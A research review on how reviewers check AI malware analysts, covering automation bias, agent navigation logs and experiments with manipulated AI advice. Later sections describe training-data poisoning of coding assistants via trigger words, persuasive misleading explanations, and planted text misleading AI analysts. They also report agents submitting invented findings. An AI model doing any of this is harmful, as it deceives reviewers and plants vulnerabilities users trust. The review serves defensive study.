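Many reviewers work from a sandbox report and never read code. *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) studied this task with an online game in which 72 novices and 38 experts classified 20 Windows programs as malicious or benign. Each report started blank, and players spent points to reveal one type of information at a time, so their choices showed what they thought most useful.

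On average, experts classified 16.1 of the 20 programs correctly and novices 13.7. Both groups mostly looked at the same things: network activity, antivirus labels, the processes the program started, the files it touched and its digital signature. Experts relied more on behaviour than on the file's static properties, which an attacker can fake more easily.

The researchers also trained two conventional machine-learning classifiers, not language models, on 21,944 reports. With access to the full reports, the classifiers did about as well as an average expert. With only the information that the experts had chosen to look at, they did worse than random guessing. The classifiers relied heavily on static properties. The file's embedded resources, such as icons and menus, were the most useful information to them, but the human players ranked these last. Part of the drop in performance may have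 come from giving the classifiers incomplete reports after training them on complete ones. Even so, a person and a machine can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A reviewer who confirms a machine's verdict by looking at the usual human evidence gains some support for the verdict but hasn't checked the machine's reasons for it.

The game also included a small test of misleading advice. Antivirus labels were available for only four of the programs, and they were wrong for two. A harmless tool for viewing disk usage had five false detections, and a piece of spyware showed no detections because the researchers had removed them.

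| Program and labels | Experts correct | Novices correct |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct labels | 29 of 31 | 59 of 64 |
| Benign, correct labels | 27 of 29 | 57 of 63 |
| Benign, false detections | 23 of 28 | 20 of 61 |
| Malicious, detections removed | 28 of 28 | 49 of 61 |

The false detections misled two-thirds of the novices but fewer than a fifth of the experts. The experts could compare the labels with the disk tool's behaviour. It read many files, as ransomware does, but never wrote to any. All 28 experts also recognised the spyware despite its clean record. This is encouraging, because a reviewer is in a similar position when an AI analyst wrongly reports that a file is clean. However, the result covers only one file, and the misleading advice was just a list of labels. A false report from an AI analyst can also include an explanation and apparent evidence.

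More than 60% of the experts misclassified the same three programs. One was a harmless keyboard-shortcut tool, written by the researchers, that intercepted keystrokes with a technique some password-stealing malware also uses. Novices did clearly better than experts on two of the three. The researchers suggest that most experts were drawn to the same wrong answer, while novices were unsure and answered more randomly. If this is right, several experts who agree may all have been misled by the same pattern.

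Many players also misjudged their own accuracy. At the end, each player reported how many programs they had been unsure about, and 49% of experts and 54% of novices had made more mistakes than the number they reported. A reviewer's feeling of certainty is therefore a poor guide to which conclusions need no further checking.

Aonzo and colleagues also report that experts looked at more information before they called a program benign. This makes sense, because an analyst has to rule out every sign of malice to reach that verdict, but the evidence is weak. The comparison appears to cover only programs that the experts got wrong, and the reported test statistic of −0.6 is much too small to support the reported significance level.

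### How AI agents move through a program

Doria and colleagues compared AI agents with people who had analysed the same two programs for an earlier study. The programs were a server with its own message format and an encrypted file manager. Graders scored each write-up out of seven for understanding. The human benchmark was the ten people, out of 48, who had earned the most points for the time they took. They averaged 6.7 points on the server and 5.5 on the file manager. Three models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, averaged between 6.6 and 6.8 on the server and between 6.0 and 6.2 on the file manager. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager.

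The agents reached this level by a different route. Doria and colleagues recorded every move between functions and counted a move as a jump if it went to a different level of the program and no direct call linked the two functions.

| Median per session | Server: agents | Server: people | File manager: agents | File manager: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that were jumps | 82% | 7% | 74% | 31% |
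| Function views that were repeats | 8% | 86% | 6% | 77% |
| Functions viewed at least once | 96% | 93% | 88% | 94% |

The people and the agents both saw nearly all of each program. The people mostly followed the calls from function to function and kept returning to functions they had already seen, while the agents fetched one function after another and rarely went back. In the best human sessions, people also renamed functions and added notes. The agents never did this in their best sessions, although they had the tools for it. A likely reason is that a person forgets the details of a function and has to look again, whereas the text an agent retrieves stays in its context window.

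The agents needed to see less of the code when it was clearer. When the same three models had the original source code instead of decompiled code, the share of functions they viewed fell from 89% to 65% on the server and from 73% to 33% on the file manager, while their scores stayed about the same.

Both programs were public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have already seen them. The approach also requires the code to fit in the model's context window. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that the full decompiled code of some was too long for even a window of a million tokens (the small units of text that models process). The share ranged from 2% of Linux system programs to 39% of Windows applications.

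### What an agent's activity log can tell a reviewer

Many AI analysts keep a log of the tools they used and the functions they retrieved. Doria and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge an agent's work from its log, so most of what follows is inference from how the agents behaved.

The strongest agents produced excellent write-ups while almost never returning to functions they had already read, so a lack of return visits is not a good reason to reject a report. Reviewers used to human colleagues may expect such visits in a careful analysis, because a colleague who finds a suspicious function and then goes back to an earlier one seems to be checking an idea. An agent may have reconsidered the earlier function without retrieving it again. This explanation is less convincing for a very large program, because the earlier text may no longer be in the context window.

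For the same reason, the log is weak evidence that the agent tested anything. An entry for the attachment's network function proves only that the agent received the code. The entry would be the same whether the agent then compared several explanations or accepted the note about the harmless parser and ignored the code.

The log is more useful for finding gaps. Suppose the report claims that the attachment contacts no server, but the agent never retrieved the functions that open connections. The claim may still be true, but the agent did not establish it by reading that code. The share of the program that the agent retrieved doesn't matter, as long as it examined the parts that the claim depends on. The experiment with source code is consistent with this, since the agents understood the programs just as well after viewing far fewer functions.

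A very short log is a warning sign. In 17 of the agents' ordinary runs, the write-up scored no points. In about 70% of these, the agent had made at most two useful tool requests, yet it still submitted a full write-up with invented claims. All of these runs came from models that anyone can download, and none from the leading commercial models. A long log is less informative, because the commercial models that made more requests did not score significantly higher than those that made fewer.

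If a reviewer finds planted text in a file, they can also use the log to see when the agent first received it. Conclusions the agent reached after that point deserve more suspicion than those it had already recorded. None of the programs in this study contained text meant to mislead the agents, so it remains unknown whether a misled agent moves through a program differently from one working normally.

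### Habits that a reviewer can borrow

A reviewer with ten minutes cannot repeat an expert's analysis but can use some of the experts' quicker habits. A later section describes a checking procedure that includes them.

- Turn the conclusion into a statement that could be false. "The file is safe" gives the reviewer nothing to look for, whereas "no reachable code opens a network connection" does.
- Think of a rival explanation before gathering more evidence, and choose a check that would come out differently if the rival were true. More copies of the same string rarely help.
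- For a claim that something never happens, look for the route that would make it happen. One is enough to refute the claim.
- Compare labels and descriptions with recorded behaviour, as the experts did with the disk tool.
- Run the program, or ask someone to run it, when reading no longer settles the question. If it may be hiding its behaviour, change the conditions and run it again.

None of these studies tested whether reviewers who adopt these habits catch more corrupted conclusions. The habits come from watching people who were good at a related task, and most of the groups were small. The tasks also differed from real reviewing, because someone solving a puzzle knows there is something to find, and more than half the programs in the malware game were malicious. A reviewer who reads a long series of clean verdicts, nearly all of them correct, has much less reason to keep looking.

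The studies also show little about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. None measured whether analysts looked harder for evidence for their hypotheses than for evidence against them. Apart from the players who saw antivirus labels, the participants were mostly testing their own ideas. By contrast, a reviewer of an AI analyst's report starts with the AI's conclusion and the reasons for it, and an attacker may have shaped both.

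## Why reviewers accept wrong advice from machines

Much of the early research on wrong advice from machines comes from aviation, where airlines had put computers in cockpits partly to reduce human error. The computers prevented some errors but made two new kinds possible. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a reviewer blocks a harmless program because the AI analyst labeled it malicious. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a reviewer overlooks a password-stealing function that was left out of the report. If the AI analyst wrongly labels a malicious file clean, the reviewer can make both errors at once by releasing the file as advised and overlooking the malicious code that was not flagged.

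Automation bias can produce either error. Complacency, a related problem, is checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants. It leads to no mistakes as long as the machine's reports are right. Even a reviewer who checks every report can still misread the evidence and accept a wrong one.

### How advice replaces checking

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that she also published with Mosier and Burdick. Each student completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half the students also had a computerised aid that announced when a gauge or the map needed a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

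The flights contained 100 events that needed a response. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The aid made students less watchful. Those who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or the map.

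On average, these students guessed that the aid had announced about 81% of events, when it had actually announced 94%. Their errors were more closely related to how they saw their own role. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. They answered this question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing.

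Students with the aid still did better overall, so the average scores did not show the new errors. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

The students may have followed wrong instructions because they never looked at the gauges, or because they looked and believed the aid instead. Skitka tested these explanations with a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Seventy students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They usually followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the simulator errors came mostly from not looking at the gauges. However, the scenario made the choice unusually easy, because reviewers rarely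 have a reliability figure for each source.

In their influential review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and complacency mainly in people who had several tasks competing for their attention.

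Automation bias also has causes other than a heavy workload. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias in pathology, cites earlier evidence of it in people who had only one task, and suggests that the difficulty of checking may contribute. If so, reviewers of malware reports are in a worse position than the students, because checking a claim about a binary can take hours, while the students could check an instruction in the simulator at a glance.

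### How advice changes the reading of evidence

Reviewers can accept wrong advice even after looking at the evidence, because the advice can affect what they see in it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights with computerised cockpits. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A reviewer may therefore honestly report supporting evidence that did not exist, which is a good reason to record the evidence during the review.

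A more recent paper, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), measured how people respond to citations. In its experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions, first alone. They then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

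In 48 cases the physician had started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. What happened next depended heavily on the citations:

| Physician's view of the model's sources | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|
| At least one source supported the wrong answer | 8 of 23 |
| No source supported it | 23 of 25 |

The physicians usually rejected wrong answers that lacked support but often accepted those that seemed to have it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the supportive citations. The physicians also judged the sources after reading the answer, so some who already found it convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Either way, inspecting the evidence did not reliably protect them from accepting wrong answers.

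Relying on citations was reasonable. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported the model's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. Apparent support is a useful sign of a right answer as long as nobody fakes it, but an attacker can fake it by planting false corroboration in a file.

### Experiments with language-model advice

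*Stuck on Suggestions* describes a strict measure of automation bias, the number of cases in which a person abandons a right answer for the machine's wrong one. Chanda and colleagues could count these cases because their physicians answered both before and after seeing the machine's advice. Other experiments compare people who received good advice with people who received bad advice. This shows how much the quality of the advice matters, but not whether bad advice is worse than none.

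*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this second kind, run in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically.

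Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. This figure averages over all six cases, so if scores fell only in the three flawed cases, the drop there was about twice as large. The wrong advice lowered scores even though the physicians had received training, had other resources and were free to ignore the model. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service.

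*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Accuracy fell to about 31% when the AI gave faulty advice, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Access to the AI also made people more confident in their answers, even when the advice was wrong. This adds to a problem that Aonzo and colleagues found among malware analysts, many of whom underestimated how many mistakes they had made.

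The largest of these experiments used dull, repetitive checking, which is closer to much security work than puzzles are. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure "according to the AI". The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

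How often the workers caught an error depended on its type. They caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules about what counted as an emission. The workers could see the whole table every time, but to catch these errors they also had to know what it meant. A reviewer might similarly notice a wrong web address in a report but miss that a function the report calls harmless could never do what the report describes.

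The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correcting them takes extra effort. Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer wrong suggestions than the other workers, but also fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The extra work made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, which did no net harm on this task. It would do more harm in a job where wrongly accepting a suggestion is much worse than wrongly rejecting one, such as reviewing an AI's verdicts that files are free of malware.

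### How far experience protects people

Experienced people resist wrong advice better, but they are still vulnerable to it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

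| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told which radiologists would resist a wrong suggestion. The very experienced group did more than twice as well as the inexperienced group when the suggestion was wrong, but still misread more than half of those mammograms. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that more training strongly reduced automation bias, though the size of the effect is very uncertain with so few people.

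Some evidence suggests that experiments exaggerate how readily people accept wrong advice from machines. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Of seven studies that gave experts tasks matching their real work, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. Online workers who want to finish quickly for a small payment may accept suggestions for reasons that don't apply to professionals.

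This is a fair criticism of experiments like the one by Beck and colleagues, but it doesn't explain the results from radiologists and physicians, who were doing something close to their jobs. Those experiments had a different weakness, because no patient would suffer from a mistake. They also contained far more wrong advice than most professionals ever see. This could bias the results in either direction, since frequent errors could put people on their guard or give them more chances to be misled.

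Soldiers in training have also been better than the public at rejecting wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier aircraft, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less than half as often.

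The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right against 52% for the public, and people who can see the right answer themselves need advice less. The comparison can't separate these explanations. The cadets did respond more sensibly to information about the adviser. They changed their answers almost twice as often when told it was thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing. This information made almost no difference to the public.

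### Which remedies had measured effects

Organisations often respond to automation bias by telling people to check the machine's advice. Skitka tested this in a second flight experiment with 144 students, who each received one of three kinds of training. The table shows how many of the aid's six wrong instructions they followed.

| What the researchers told students | Wrong instructions followed (average) |
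|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make omission and commission errors, which they can avoid in certain ways | 2.59 |

Only the last kind of training had a statistically reliable effect. It cut commission errors by about a third, though these students still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions. It did not reduce omission errors. This matters for clean verdicts, where the reviewer's main problem is often something the report leaves out.

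Two other measures in the same experiment had no measurable effect: displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and adding a second crew member who shared responsibility for watching the instruments. A security team that requires reviewers to verify AI reports, or has two people sign them off, therefore shouldn't assume that either rule has made corrupted conclusions less likely to get through.

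A warning about a particular case seems more useful than a general one. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians already trained in AI. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, as in the earlier physician trial. Half of the physicians saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9 points).

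The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show how much the coloured light contributed. The light depended on ratings from three other language models, which is reasonable for ordinary errors. But if all the models read the same malicious file, text planted in it might mislead the raters too, and a reassuring light on a corrupted conclusion could be worse than no light.

Letting reviewers see the machine fail is another promising remedy. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some trainees were only told that the aid might be wrong, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had seen it fail later looked at more of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, though still not as much as they should have. The trainees who later followed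 a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least.

Beck and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict this. They made the first three suggestions all wrong for half of their workers and all right for the others, and this made no difference to how well the workers checked the remaining seven. This is probably because the workers had to spot the early errors themselves, and anyone who missed them had no reason to become more careful. If so, reviewers need to learn afterwards which reports were wrong. In ordinary security work they often don't find out, because a corrupted conclusion that they accept may never be discovered.

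Holding people accountable or paying them for accuracy has mostly not helped much. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who privately felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people, and the study does not show how to make others feel accountable. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their workers and found no meaningful improvement, perhaps because the bonus was small. Shaw and Nave found that incentives generally improved performance, but faulty advice still lowered it.

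Naming the errors during training, warning people about particular cases and letting them experience failures each had a measured benefit in one modest-sized experiment. None of these remedies made people reliable, and the experiments did not involve an adversary who could adapt to the remedy.

### When people reject good advice

People also reject correct machine advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake become more reluctant to use it, even when it outperforms humans. The failures that make trainees check a machine's advice more carefully could therefore also make them ignore it.

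Rejecting correct advice can be more common than automation bias. Both the cadets and the public in the aircraft experiment rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the model offered the right answer in 171 cases where the physician had started with a wrong one, and the physician didn't adopt it in 61 of them. Physicians gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one in only 17 cases.

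Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, a warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it with their own wrong judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier study, used the same aircraft task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to be averse to it. Automation bias was greatest among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI tools could therefore leave a new reviewer more trusting than before.

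Choosing sceptical reviewers is also only a partial solution. In the emissions experiment, workers with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate because they caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Their scepticism was an advantage there because four in seven suggestions in the scored tables were wrong.

Suppose that a sceptical reviewer catches ten more of every 100 wrong conclusions but also rejects five more of every 100 right ones. If half of the conclusions are wrong, the scepticism is clearly worthwhile. If only one in 100 is wrong, the reviewer catches one more error in 1,000 conclusions and rejects about 50 more sound findings. That may still be worthwhile if the error would have let in a serious attack, but the team has to find time to investigate the 50 sound findings as well.

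An attacker could also try to exploit aversion to machine advice, because reviewers who have seen an AI analyst report invented findings might later dismiss a genuine warning from it.

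## How analysts and developers fare with wrong or manipulated AI advice

Few experiments on wrong AI advice have tested professional software analysts or developers. The most detailed one on reverse engineers involved no attacker. It shows how people cope with an AI's ordinary mistakes, which makes it a useful baseline for the experiments in which someone manipulated the advice.

### Reverse engineers with a fallible assistant

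Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, recorded 48 people for a total of 109 hours while they reverse engineered two small programs, a server and a file manager. Half described themselves as experts and half as novices. Newer AI agents have since matched the best of these 48 people on the same two programs.

Each participant analysed two programs, one with a language model and one without. The model worked inside the decompiler. Participants could ask it to summarise or rename a function, rename variables, recognise a known algorithm, explain a library function or look for vulnerabilities, and they could also chat with it freely. They could not run either program.

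Participants then explained in writing how to get at a protected file, and two researchers scored each write-up out of eight. The rate of understanding was the score divided by the minutes spent. With the model's help, novices' average rate rose by about 98%, from a little over two points an hour to a little over four, while experts' average rate hardly changed. Novices with the model did not differ significantly from experts, but with groups this small, a real difference could easily go undetected. The rate can also rise because people finish sooner, and a reviewer deciding whether a claim is true needs understanding more than speed.

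The experts used the model's help, but it mostly changed where they spent their time. They finished four functions that contained standard algorithms much faster than experts without the model, but spent much longer on two functions that the programs' authors had designed themselves. The model was good at recognising standard algorithms, and gave 85% of those functions a suitable name, compared with 66% for the human participants. It did no better than they did on the other functions.

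Participants who named more functions and variables themselves tended to understand the program better, but names supplied by the model were not linked to understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to a guess about what the code does. Alternatively, people who already understand a program may find it easier to name things. If the first explanation is right, a reviewer who receives a fully labelled program from an AI analyst has skipped a step that would have helped them judge it.

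The best performers asked the model an average of 1.7 questions about each function, compared with 3.4 for the worst. Nine of the ten best performers asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it. Struggling participants probably asked more because they were struggling, so this doesn't prove that repeated questions do harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

### Flaws that the model invented

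Ten of the 48 write-ups by people using the model contained at least one false statement about the program, as did ten of the 48 by people working without it. On this evidence, the model did not make people wrong more often.

Three participants who used the model made a kind of error that nobody made without it. They reported that the server had a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker's input overrun the memory intended for it, but no such flaw existed. The model had suggested it to each of them, in a different function each time, when they asked it to look for vulnerabilities. All three spent more than three times as long as average on the function and still reported the flaw.

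Three people is a small number, but participants asked the model to find vulnerabilities in only 34 of their 1,517 requests. Those who asked more often tended to score lower, though weaker analysts may have asked more. This feature also drew the most scepticism in the survey afterwards, and one novice concluded that searching by hand would have been quicker.

The ban on running the programs probably made the invented flaws harder to reject. Showing from the code alone that no input could cause the overflow takes much longer than running the server in a debugger and sending it an overlong message to see what happens.

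The study ran in 2024 and 2025, so participants chose from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its finding that experts gain almost nothing from these models is therefore a poor guide to what they would gain from a current one. Its evidence on how people react to a plausible false claim should stay relevant longer, because those reactions also depend on the people.

The invented overflows were also accidental, and they wasted little besides the analysts' time. An attacker would usually prefer the AI analyst to make the opposite error and omit a real malicious function. The experiment was not designed to show how people would respond to such omissions.

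### Developers with a poisoned coding assistant

Attackers can also corrupt a model before anyone uses it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model gives harmful output when a request contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. The user has the same problem as when an attacker plants text in a malware file, because the advice is usually sound but goes wrong where the attacker wants it to.

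In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether professional developers would notice that an AI coding tool had been poisoned. They recruited 30 people from three software companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Twelve worked mainly in security. Ten developers had a tool that wrote code from a description, ten had a tool that suggested how to complete a line, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers had poisoned both tools without telling the developers.

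The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, retrieve student records from a database, and look up the internet address of a website. The triggers were ordinary terms likely to come up in these tasks. Each one made the tools suggest code that worked but contained a well-known weakness. The table shows how many developers left each weakness in their finished code. One developer without a tool did not complete the encryption task.

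| Weakness in the finished code | Poisoned code generator | Poisoned line completion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption method | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Database query that an attacker can alter | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command that an attacker can alter | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In 33 of the 34 cases in the generator column, the weakness came directly from the poisoned suggestion, but the tool did not necessarily cause all 33. Nearly everyone wrote an unsafe database query even without AI, so the poisoned suggestion made little difference on that task. The weak encryption method is much better evidence of harm, because only one developer without a tool chose it.

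The experiment shows that professionals readily accept planted weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much poisoning adds to the ordinary risk of using such a tool, because it had no group with an unpoisoned assistant. Some of these developers might have received unsafe code even without poisoning. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable.

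Most of the developers using the code generator skimmed its suggestion and checked that the program did what the task required. Four of them were not confident that they understood the code they submitted. Testing whether the program worked could not reveal its security flaws, because data encrypted with a fixed key still looks encrypted, and an unsafe query still returns the right students.

Line completion did less damage, mainly because the developers using it usually started from an example on the web and often knew what they wanted to write before the tool suggested anything. One developer with the code generator benefited similarly by not using it for the website task, having noticed that its suggestions made other solutions harder to think of. That developer's code for the task was secure.

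Security specialists did better than the other developers with the code generator but worse with line completion. With the code generator, they left weaknesses in 12 of 16 possible places, compared with 22 of 24 for the other developers. With line completion, they left them in 13 of 16, compared with 11 of 24. The groups were too small to show that expertise makes people worse, but the results offer little evidence that it protects them. Interviews showed that most of the specialists already knew about the dangers, and some had guessed that the study concerned security. They said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available.

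One specialist first chose a secure encryption method. When the program failed for an unrelated reason, the specialist turned to the completion tool and accepted its suggestion to use the weak method. Similarly, a reviewer could ask an AI analyst to explain an error message and accept a reassuring conclusion about the file that comes with the answer.

These developers were paid a small amount to write code unrelated to their jobs. People whose job is to review others' conclusions might look harder for security problems. But the specialists' results suggest that knowing about a type of weakness is not enough when the task at hand focuses people's attention on something else.

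### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

An AI analyst's report usually explains its conclusion. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied what happens when an attacker controls the explanation. They recruited 205 people from a US university and an online work platform and showed each person 40 multiple-choice exam questions, along with an AI's answer to every question and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written persuasive explanations for them. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

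The researchers measured the effect as a trust gap:

*trust gap = average trust in wrong answers with misleading explanations − average trust in right answers with valid explanations*

If people could tell misleading explanations from valid ones, the gap would be well below zero. A gap near zero means that people trusted the misleading explanations almost as much as the valid ones, and a positive gap means that they trusted the misleading ones more.

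| Ratings included | Wrong answer | Right answer | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.4 |
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Participant relied on their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |

Overall, participants trusted wrong answers about 92% as much as right ones. The study emphasises the smaller gap of 0.06, which covers the roughly two-thirds of ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation. That figure probably exaggerates the danger, because participants who recognised a wrong answer from their own knowledge would often have given that as their reason, so the comparison leaves out many of the people who caught the error.

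The difference between easy and hard questions matters more for security. People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more than right ones on hard questions. A reviewer of an unfamiliar program may know a great deal about malware but nothing yet about this file. Unless they examine it, they are in much the same position as a participant facing a hard question.

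The most persuasive explanations combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals generally worked less well. A competent security report is also neutral in tone and full of specific evidence, so reviewers can't use a report's style to tell a corrupted conclusion from a sound one.

The attacker in this experiment had more control than a malware author normally has, because a malware author writes the file but the AI analyst writes the explanation. Still, if planted text misleads the analyst, it may explain its conclusion as fluently as usual, and the attacker would then get a persuasive explanation without writing it.

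All of these results are based on self-reported trust. The participants made no decision that depended on the answer, and someone who rated an answer 5 out of 7 might still have checked it before acting. A security team needs to know how much people rely on a system, which is different from how much they report trusting it. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that the participants were not professionals in the subjects they were judging.

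Participants showed little sign of becoming more suspicious over the 40 questions. Their average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5, although three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The study also reports that trust fell as participants "detected" more attacks in a row, reaching about 2 after ten. But it counted an attack as detected whenever a participant rated a wrong answer 3 or below, so someone who gave low ratings throughout would produce the same pattern without becoming more suspicious.

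### Radiologists and altered scans

Radiologists are a useful comparison because they are experts in the material they examine. In *CT-GAN* (2019), three radiologists with two to seven years' experience read CT scans of lungs that the researchers had altered. A neural network had redrawn a small block of each scan to add or remove a tumour. With a hospital's permission, the researchers also showed that an intruder could intercept scans inside it using a small device that took 30 seconds to install.

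The radiologists first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. They were almost perfect on the 20 untouched scans. On scans with added tumours, they diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings. On scans from which the network had removed every tumour, they found no cancer in 81 of 90. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some visual noise near one of the removals. A cancer-detection model that read the same scans did no better.

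The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to look for fake and missing tumours in 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 70% for added tumours, but only from 95.8% to 90% for removed ones. The paper's own counts by patient put the rate for removals at 90% before the warning too, so the warning may not have helped the radiologists detect them. The warned radiologists identified only two of 30 removals and reported five others where nothing was missing.

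The difference is probably because a suspicious radiologist can inspect an added tumour, while a removed one leaves what looks like healthy tissue, and a lung contains a lot of healthy tissue. Skitka's training similarly helped flight students with wrong advice but not with missed problems.

Warned experts can do well against cruder forgeries. In a further test, one of the radiologists looked at 20 scans, ten with genuine tumours and ten with tumours pasted in by a simple program. The radiologist caught all ten fakes, but also called three of the genuine tumours fake. As with Fetterman's copied comments in malware, success against careless attackers is weak evidence of success against careful ones.

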